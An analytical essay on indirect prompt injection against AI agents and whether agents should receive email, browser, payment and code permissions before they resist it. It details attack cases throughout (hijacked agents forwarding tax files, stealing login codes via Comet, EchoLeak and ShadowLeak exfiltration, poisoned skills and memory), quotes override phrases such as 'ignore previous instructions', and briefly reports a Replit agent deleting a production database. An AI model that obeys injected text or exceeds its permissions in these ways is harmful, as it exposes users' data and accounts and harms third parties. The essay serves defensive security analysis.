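# Prompt injection resistance as a condition for giving AI agents access and permissions

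## What prompt injection is and why agents are open to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority over it. The attack has been publicly known since 2022, when its usual targets were translation demos and novelty bots. It matters more now because companies sell agents, which are language models that read mail, browse the web, run code and spend money on a user's behalf. Many people therefore think agents should not get these powers until they can resist the attack.

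OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case involving Atlas, the company's web browser, whose agent mode clicks and types in the user's own pages. A user asks the agent to summarise the key points of her unread email. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the agent to forward her tax documents to an outside address.

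The agent starts with the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools it may use, and the user's request, all as text. The model's output is also text, and some of it is tool calls, structured lines such as "list unread messages" that ordinary software around the model executes. The software fetches the messages and appends them to everything the model has read so far. The model then computes its next step from all of this text, including the stranger's passage. If its training against injected instructions works, it writes a summary. If not, it makes another tool call, this time to search the mailbox for tax documents. The software appends the results to the text, and the model then calls the send function with the stranger's address as the recipient. The mail server accepts the request because it comes from the user's own account, through a program she authorised. The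 attacker needs neither her password nor a bug in the mail software.

OpenAI also describes an attack that succeeded in a test. The company had trained an automated attacker, which planted a message in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the message and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then used the exploit to harden the product.

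### Agents, permissions and untrusted content

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describes a system that receives a goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts, observes the result and revises its plan, repeating the process until it finishes. The survey adds that a human checks the system far less often than it acts, which is most of the difference between an agent and a chatbot. A reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with a bank login may transfer money because of the same error before anyone checks.

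A permission is a standing authorisation for an agent to read a kind of data or take a kind of action, and an agent's access is the set of all its permissions. The user in the email case had granted at least two permissions, to read mail and to send it, but her request needed only the first.

Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for. The term refers only to the content's source, and nearly all of it is harmless. For a browser agent, OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages, and calls this surface effectively unbounded. Syed and colleagues point out that reading such material is part of an agent's normal work. A mail assistant that read nothing from strangers would avoid attacks in their messages but would be of little use.

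Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone other than its legitimate principals, the people whose instructions it ought to carry out. In the direct form, the attacker is the application's own user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the text arrives through untrusted content, and the user is usually the victim. In writing about agents, "prompt injection" mostly refers to the indirect form.

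Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether a failed attempt counts. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for an earlier browsing agent, applies the term when the model follows the untrusted instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, also applies it to attempts to override instructions. The difference matters mainly for counting attacks.

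The founding paper on indirect prompt injection is *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). They observed that everyone had so far assumed the attacker was the user. They argued that once an application retrieves web pages or documents, a stranger can steer it remotely by leaving text where it is likely to look. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They also expected personal assistants that read and send mail to become targets for data theft and for worms, since an agent that reads an injected message can pass it on to the next inbox. They noted that the attacker may not need to script the attack, because a capable model given only the goal can work out the steps, and this observation has held up particularly well.

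### Jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes

Simon Willison, the software developer who popularized the term "prompt injection", uses it for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to somebody else's untrusted text. An attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Both definitions are recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that many people take "prompt injection" to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking.

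Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection as Willison does. NIST, the US standards institute, put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification. The disagreement concerns only the direct form, so it has little bearing on what agents may have access to. That decision does depend on who wants the harm. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and a developer can train the model to refuse the request. But the user who wanted her inbox summarised asked for nothing that a model should refuse.

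Agents also send private documents to the wrong people with no attacker involved. The Operator System Card sorts harms by which party is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or an adversarial website. To measure the model's mistakes, OpenAI ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases where the agent removed email labels in bulk.

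A misdirected email looks the same in the outbox whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker caused it. Mistakes happen more or less at random, and many hardly matter, so the error rate on typical tasks is a fair guide to next month's rate. But an attacker picks the document and the recipient, and can reword a failed attack and try again. An agent that almost never makes mistakes on typical tasks may therefore still be easy to hijack, and no number of trouble-free inbox summaries would reveal that weakness.

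### Why the flaw is hard to remove

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and so read or delete other people's records. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the username separately, so the database engine never interprets the username as a command, whatever it contains.

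Several people noticed the likeness to SQL injection in 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term "prompt injection" ten days later. The term caught on in September, when Willison (2022) proposed it independently in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had by then published examples in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation prompt because the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. Willison hoped that the fix for SQL injection would work here too, through an interface that accepted instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had such an interface, and that attacks through the data parameter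 still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture models used at the time.

Agents are open to prompt injection because a language model receives all its text as a single list. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The model then predicts what comes next in the list. Willison's *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, discusses a training course, made in partnership with OpenAI, that advised developers to enclose untrusted text in punctuation marks. In 2023 he got around this defence with text that didn't use the marks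 at all. The marks were just more tokens in the list, so nothing guaranteed that the model would treat the text between them differently.

Developers now wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as system instructions, user request or tool output, and train models to use tool output as information but not to follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that state. They then applied it to text that read like a user's request but carried the tool tag. In three of the models, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 79% to 88%, compared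 with 88% to nearly 100% when such text carried the user tag. The internal state was therefore similar whether text came from the user or only sounded as if it did. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models do not obey everything they read. In the same paper, plain injected commands to upload a secret file succeeded in 0–2% of 100 attempts on every model except one small open model, where they succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models having memorised what familiar attacks look like, without learning to track where text comes from. That would explain why new attacks keep working, but I think it is plausible rather than established, because the classifier needs access to a model's internals and its readings therefore come from open models.

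In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that databases have a real distinction between instructions and data, which parameterised queries enforce. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking out the data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add one. He sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed in the way SQL injection was, and OpenAI also thinks it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

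David C prefers a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a program that has some authority and is tricked into using it for an outsider who doesn't. The email agent fits this description because it is allowed to send the user's mail and the stranger is not. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers have to plan for it to be confused.

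This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent will fail, and that rate could still be low. People also lack an equivalent of parameterised queries to separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and whom customers lie to every day. The employer expects some of the lies to work, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a human does, but this is a forecast from a company that sells agents.

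The comparison with SQL makes the problem look easier than it is in one respect, because a database never has to act on a customer's name, while an agent often has to act on what it reads. Some users tell an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, a kind of request OpenAI advises against. The task is then to act on instructions in the emails, and even if the agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would still have to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow.

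Attackers increasingly exploit this weakness. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to deceive employees. OpenAI reproduces an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which a bland follow-up message about restructuring includes a request for an employee's details in its to-do list. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. Such a message contains little suspicious wording for a filter to catch, so the filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to identify it.

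David C advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to estimate the possible damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

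## Which permissions are dangerous, and in what combination

How much damage an attacker could do with an agent's tools depends on four abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content, changing things (such as deleting a file or placing an order), and sending data out. Untrusted content gives the attacker a way in, and the other three abilities determine how much harm a successful hijack can do. Product labels such as "email access" tend not to distinguish between these abilities.

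The ability to send data out is the hardest of these to spot, because it comes with permissions that sound harmless. An agent fetches a web page by sending a request that contains the page's address. An attacker who owns the website can tell the agent to add a line from the user's mail to the end of that address, and then read the line in the server's records. Willison says data can also leave when an agent loads an image, or even when it shows the user a link to click.

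### Email, browsing, payment and code

A hijacked agent with access to a user's mailbox can forward her mail to a stranger, write to her contacts in her name and delete messages. She can usually recover deleted messages from the bin, but she can't recall messages that have been delivered or make stolen mail private again. Some of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the agent, such as a friend who trusts a fraudulent message because it came from her address.

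An agent with access to a mailbox can also expose accounts it has no permission to use. Most websites let a customer who has forgotten her password request a reset link, which they email to her on the assumption that only she reads her mail. An attacker who knows the address can request the link, have the hijacked agent forward it, and choose a new password. In Willison's sample attack, an email asks the assistant to forward the user's password resets and then delete them from her inbox so that she doesn't notice. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox afterwards doesn't restore her access to the other accounts. A second check on a separate device, such as a code from a phone app, blocks this route for accounts that require one.

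Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, described the attack in August 2025 in *Agentic Browser Security*. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page with instructions hidden in a comment. The agent looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened her Gmail to read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could collect them. Perplexity issued fixes, which Brave judged incomplete. Trail of Bits, a security firm Perplexity had hired to test Comet before its launch, also extracted private data from Gmail, using four injection techniques. Both attacks were tests by researchers and had no real victims.

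The Comet attack worked because the browser was already logged in to Gmail. An agent in a fresh browser with no logins can see only public pages. In the user's own browser, it can do whatever the user can do on each logged-in site, which may include reading bank statements or changing a delivery address. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Some of the actions an agent can take in a browser are easy to reverse and others are not, so "browsing" has no single level of risk.

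A hijacked agent with permission to make payments can buy from the attacker's shop or send money directly. The immediate loss cannot exceed the card limit or account balance. Cardholders can often dispute a charge, which may shift the loss to the merchant or the bank. Bank transfers are harder to recover, and cryptocurrency payments are harder still. Who finally bears the loss depends on liability rules, which differ between countries and payment methods.

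Permission to run code can include all the other permissions. A program on a developer's computer can read files, open network connections and use any password or key stored there. A backup makes deletion reversible if the agent can't reach the backup. A company can replace stolen keys once it notices the theft, but by then the attacker may have used them. If the company sells software, its customers may be harmed too, because an attacker who controls the developer's machine can alter the product before it ships.

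### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison named three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data". Exposure covers any way attacker-controlled text or images could reach the model. He argues that if an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

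Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on 31 October of that year, turns this warning into a design rule for developers. Until research allows them to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", an agent must satisfy no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- A: it takes in "untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it is able to reach "sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it has the power to "change state or communicate externally"

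If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session that carries over nothing it has read, the agent shouldn't operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule's stated purpose is to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, so it may not prevent lesser ones.

The limit applies to a whole session because injected text stays in the model's input and can influence every later step. Meta allows an agent to change its configuration partway through. For instance, an agent may browse the open web and then open internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

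The rule covers more than the trifecta because property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and property C includes making changes as well as sending data out. Three common designs show how much this matters.

The first example is a summariser with no tools, into which a user pastes a confidential contract and a page from a stranger's website. It passes both tests because, although it handles private data and untrusted content, it cannot act or communicate externally. An injected instruction could still make the summary false. Meta classifies misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but that classification is less reasonable for a contract summary than for a restaurant review.

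The summariser passes only if the program that displays its answer sends nothing out either. Developers can easily get this wrong, as EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows. Copilot answers an employee's questions by fetching relevant company emails and files and adding them to the model's input. An attacker could send her a single email with instructions to find sensitive material and write it into a web address in the answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how this email got past Microsoft's defences. The classifier for injected prompts missed it, and an unusual way of writing the link escaped the filter that removes links. Copilot could load content only from approved sites, so the address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything.

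Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no case of anyone using it against customers.

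A coding agent with network access fails both tests. It reads documentation and other people's code, it can see the company's source code and keys, and it can contact any server. Willison (2025) reports an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. An online integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The agent read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious website in its browser.

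Without a network connection, an agent doesn't have the full trifecta, because it can't send anything to the attacker. But it still fails the Rule of Two if it reads untrusted files and can alter sensitive code. The Rule of Two is correct here, because a hijacked agent can still delete the project or insert a back door into code that the company later publishes.

Meta suggests that an internal coding agent can keep both its access and its power to act if it reads only trustworthy material, which the developer selects by checking who wrote it. Who wrote the material is a better test than where it is stored, because outsiders can sometimes put text into internal systems. In an attack called ForcedLeak, malicious text entered a company's Salesforce customer database through a public enquiry form. When an employee asked the Salesforce agent to process the enquiry, the agent treated the text as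 authoritative and leaked other records, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

A shopping agent with a stored card reads product pages and reviews by strangers, communicates with shops, and can spend money. If it can also see the card number, it has the full trifecta. A developer can keep the number inside a payment service, so that the agent can buy things without seeing it. The agent might then hold no private data worth stealing and so fall outside the trifecta, but a fake product page could still persuade it to buy from the attacker. The Rule of Two covers this case if the payment service counts as a sensitive system. Meta's own travel-booking example suggests that it does, since the agent there needs human confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

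### What the rules leave out

Willison defined the trifecta to explain data theft, so its main gap is destructive attacks, which don't require a way to get data out. In one case reported by Help Net Security, someone submitted a malicious code change to the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant, with an instruction to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The article lists this case among dangers that need no attacker, although it involved one. Its other example, a Replit agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, fits that category better.

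The Rule of Two allows a combination that may still be dangerous. Meta's original diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labeled every overlap between two of its three circles "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change state may do harm even without access to private or sensitive systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta accepted the point about the label and changed the diagram, explaining that it had meant the rule as a minimum, not as sufficient security.

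Meta's research assistant has the combination of capabilities that worried Willison. It runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins, but it can fill out forms and send requests to arbitrary addresses. An attacker who hijacked it would learn little about the user but could make it post spam or harass a third party. The user might never find out, because the harm would fall on other people.

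Both rules also treat each property as either present or absent. A gift card with $20 on it and a company's main bank account would both count as access to a sensitive system, though the bank account needs far more protection. A developer who followed the Rule of Two strictly might ask for approval of every small purchase, and users who see that many requests stop reading them. Developers have to assess separately whether the possible loss is small or reversible.

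A new session is clean only if nothing carries over from the last one, but many agents now save notes about the user and their past work. An injected instruction that gets into those notes can reappear in a later session, when the agent has different permissions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that research teams demonstrated four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, including one that used poisoned memory. A developer who relies on the Rule of Two therefore has to treat saved notes as untrusted content if the agent wrote them after reading strangers' text.

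Users can also assemble a dangerous combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting tools to agents, and each connected program is called an MCP server. Someone might add one server for company files and another for web search, neither of which looks alarming alone. A single server can also be enough, and Willison points to GitHub's official one, which could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes. According to figures from the security vendor Noma, reported by Help Net Security, half of the popular MCP servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Noma sells security products, and its figure measures only how often the three capabilities occur together, but it suggests that the trifecta is common.

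This combination of permissions is common because useful agents need it. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from the security vendor Sophos, says that companies want agents that can read their data, understand outside material and take action, and that pilot projects have failed when the limits were too tight. Meta admits that its rule is a poor fit for some uses that people want, such as a background process that can't stop to ask a human.

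### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the Comet attacks and the Antigravity attack were all demonstrations. In ShadowLeak, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker's website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. A demonstration proves that an attack was possible against a real product on a particular date, but not that any criminal used it. The 2026 Sophos article still called the threat "mostly theory", with no widely known catastrophe at a large company so far.

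The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a company could have lost data to ShadowLeak and had no record of it on its own machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that the attack's outgoing request came from the service that ran the agent, so it might never have shown up in the user's browser or in her employer's monitoring.

Criminals have used injection for smaller gains. In December 2025 a website used 24 injection techniques at once to get past an AI system that screens advertisements. The vendor Palo Alto Networks found the case, which AI Productivity describes in *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*. A screening system has few permissions, and the attacker wanted only a favourable verdict from it.

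Add-ons that people install in their agents carry more serious attacks. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task, so a malicious skill can be a prompt injection that the user installs herself. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that reviewers manually confirmed 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub, a public collection of skills. Some installed malware and others stole data. The security vendor ESET counted over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, or about one in 300, according to Live in the Future. Neither count measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything as a result.

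Ox Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills and ordinary software packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions telling agents to send data out. These percentages cover only components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so applying them to all skills would greatly overstate how common injections are.

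Some of the best-known attacks on agent software used ordinary malicious code rather than prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two. A version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, was available with a back door for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The publisher of postmark-mcp, an MCP server, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code to steal data. In both cases the malicious code would have run however well the model resisted injected instructions, so the attacks are good evidence that criminals target agents but poor evidence of how often injection succeeds.

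There are two large studies of injections in web pages, both using Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Google published one of them in April 2026. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the company's Gemini model to sort the results by intent, and checked the remainder by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and warnings to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly as crude experiments, and the researchers saw little sign of the advanced methods that security experts had already published. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give absolute counts, so the rise could have started from a few dozen pages or many thousands.

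*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), a study independent of Google, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had placed about four fifths of these injections, and under 2% came from user comments. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these tried to extract information, and nine of the 13 asked only for the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Thousands came from people defending their own sites, either by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal details or by trying to expose automated visitors.

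Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these texts worked by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structural markup, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An agent that browses random pages today is therefore unlikely to encounter an injection, or to obey one if it does.

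An attacker with a particular victim in mind wouldn't rely on random browsing, though, and these scans would probably miss a careful attack. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 set phrases, most of them variants of "ignore previous instructions". They report that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, but a search for override phrases was unlikely to find much else. OpenAI considers messages that read like routine office correspondence the most effective, and those contain none of these phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, and the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks both arrived by email.

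## The claim that agents must resist injection before they get access

After attacks like EchoLeak, it is natural to make an agent's access depend on how well it resists injection. People use this precondition claim to mean two different things.

The claim can be a norm, that agents *should not* get sensitive permissions until they resist injection, or a prediction, that they *will not* get them until then because whoever controls the access will refuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* contains both. It argues that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw, which is a norm. It also warns that the flaw could be a "showstopper" for agents that act online by themselves, which is a prediction.

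Only the prediction that companies will hold back permissions while agents are easy to hijack supports the conclusion that research on resistance widens what agents are allowed to do. If the prediction is correct, a researcher who makes agents harder to hijack also leads companies to release those permissions. This would be true even if the norm that agents should resist injection before they get access were wrong, for instance because companies were more cautious than the danger warranted. The norm doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because it could be correct and everybody could still ignore it. Agents would then get mailboxes and bank logins whatever researchers did, and better resistance would only make hijackings rarer.

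People who accept the norm disagree about how strict it is. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) recalls writing, two days before that browser agent launched, that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". If he is right that nobody can build one safely, the norm rules these products out for good. David C takes a milder view, which leaves room for systems that can tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. He writes that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

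### The argument and its weak points

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers can hijack agents that read untrusted content.
2. When an agent has sensitive permissions, the expected loss from hijacking outweighs the benefit of the access.
3. The people who grant access act on this, and withhold it.
4. So if agents become harder to hijack, these people will grant more access.

The norm depends only on the claims about hijacking and loss, plus the modest principle that people shouldn't accept a bad bet. The prediction also depends on the claim about how people behave. It can hold even if the loss doesn't outweigh the benefit, as long as the people who grant access believe that it does.

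Test results for the newest agents somewhat weaken the claim that attackers can hijack them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely released model, describes a test in which agents running on Astra received 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 written by an automated attacker. None of the attacks succeeded. Astra did worse against attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, which estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success 8.5% of the time. Attackers can therefore still hijack agents, and the rest of the argument depends on how often they will.

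The claim about loss is easier to judge as a product of four numbers:

expected yearly loss = *N* × *a* × *s* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of exposures in a year (times when an agent with sensitive permissions reads untrusted content), *a* is the share of exposures that contain an attack, *s* is the share of those attacks that succeed, and *L* is the average loss from a success. The expected loss from random browsing is tiny. Khodayari and colleagues measured eight injected pages per million, with at most 8% of injections obeyed. At those rates, an agent that read 10,000 pages a year would obey an injected instruction at most about once in 156 years. Even if every success cost $10,000, the expected loss would be at most $64 a year, and an agent that saved its user an hour a week would easily be worth that.

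The expected loss is higher when an attacker wants a particular victim's data. Suppose an attacker sends a company's agent ten tailored emails a year and one in ten works. The company should expect about one theft a year, and each could lose it far more than $10,000. The share of exposures that contain an attack would probably also rise as more agents got bank logins, because there would be more to steal. So the claim about loss is probably false for someone whose agent compares hotel prices, and probably true for a hospital that lets an agent email patient records. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido makes a similarly limited judgement in an interview for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025). He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users "right now", until there are clearer boundaries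 on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has fully solved either, and employers still give their staff email accounts. The Decoder calls this comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the losses from giving agents access exceed the benefits. A more serious difference is that thousands of agents run on the same model, so an email that fools one may well fool many others, which is less true of a company's employees.

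The claim about behaviour is the most doubtful, because the people who grant access often don't bear the loss. A developer can earn a subscription fee from a user who loses her mail. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that developers will likewise adopt language models without waiting for a defence. The best reply is that developers do bear some of the loss, since business customers can refuse a product they distrust, and that at least one developer has held back access and cited injection as the reason.

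Even cautious companies might not grant more access when resistance improves, because they may have other reasons to withhold it, such as the agent's own mistakes. But the prediction can hold even if injection isn't the only obstacle, as long as better resistance would lead companies to grant some of the access they now withhold.

### Claude for Chrome

The best evidence for the prediction comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its browser extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser with her existing logins. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced it on 26 August 2025 for 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic disclosed that its test attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time with its new safeguards. It wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before general release and wanted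 to get attack success rates much closer to zero. It also blocked the agent from certain kinds of website, including financial services.

Anthropic widened access over the following months. Its *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record that the extension expanded to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September. It reached all Max subscribers on 24 November, according to VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025). Anthropic wrote that its improvements in robustness had "informed our decision" to include all Max subscribers, and added that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. On 18 December it opened the beta to every paid plan, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

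Anthropic made its Claude in Chrome extension generally available in the second half of 2026. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company says that its defences against prompt injection gave it "the confidence" to do so. The extension was already open to all paid plans, so the release did little to widen its audience. The larger change was that Claude could now act in the browser without the user approving each action, because a separate model, called a classifier, first checks whether the action matches the user's request. Anthropic says that new classifiers made this extra autonomy possible. This is the closest any company has come on record to saying that better defences against injection led it to grant more access.

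Anthropic's staged release is only limited evidence that access depended on resistance to injection. Software companies often release products in stages even when security isn't a concern. Anthropic called browser agents "inevitable" in its first announcement, which suggests that it was deciding only when to release one. The September expansion came just three weeks after the pilot began, and its release notes list new features, such as longer workflows, but no new attack success rate. The pilot also included an experimental "autonomous mode", so some users could already let Claude act with few approvals when the attack success rate was 11.2%. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting each release as justified by its progress on security.

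Anthropic's confidence at each stage also depended on which attacks it had thought to test. It later ran stronger attacks from professional testers, and these attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, the best model in the November 2025 release, when it was protected by that month's strongest safeguards.

Still, Anthropic publicly set its condition for general release in August 2025, before it knew how quickly the attack rate would fall, so the condition is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But the condition was vague, and by December anyone who paid for Claude could use the extension. For most of the wait, then, Anthropic was restricting the extension's autonomy more than access to it.

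### Atlas, Comet and the advice to block them

OpenAI moved faster, making an agent with a browser available to subscribers on three paid plans on launch day in July 2025. It relied on the agent to ask permission before consequential actions, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. The Atlas browser followed in October. Nolan reports that security researchers soon showed they could manipulate its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. OpenAI had known about this kind of attack and had worked on defences long before the launch.

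On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the same post, it announced that all Atlas users had received a newly trained model, and it promised to keep finding and fixing attacks. This is strong evidence against the strictest form of the prediction, because OpenAI sells the agent even though it doesn't expect to ever stop every attack.

Perplexity's Comet is a worse case, because Trail of Bits had hijacked it before the launch. Perplexity may have fixed what Trail of Bits found, but Brave's later attack shows that Perplexity released the browser before it was hard to hijack.

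The companies may have been wrong to launch, so their launches don't count against the norm. Launching also doesn't mean that they ignored the risk. Atlas has a logged-out mode, where the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch mode, where the user has to confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages or making payments. OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's logins. OpenAI took the danger of injection into account in how it offered access, but it left much of the decision to users, who may not know how large the danger is.

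Companies that buy software can be stricter than those that sell it. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, told heads of information security to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Gartner says the ban should last until companies can adequately manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. If a company follows this advice, the prediction holds for its own employees.

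Better resistance to injection might not be enough to lift such a ban, though, because Gartner's other reasons could still apply to an agent that ignored every injected instruction. Those reasons included agents reasoning badly, making expensive and incorrect purchases, and completing compulsory security training for employees who get them to do it.

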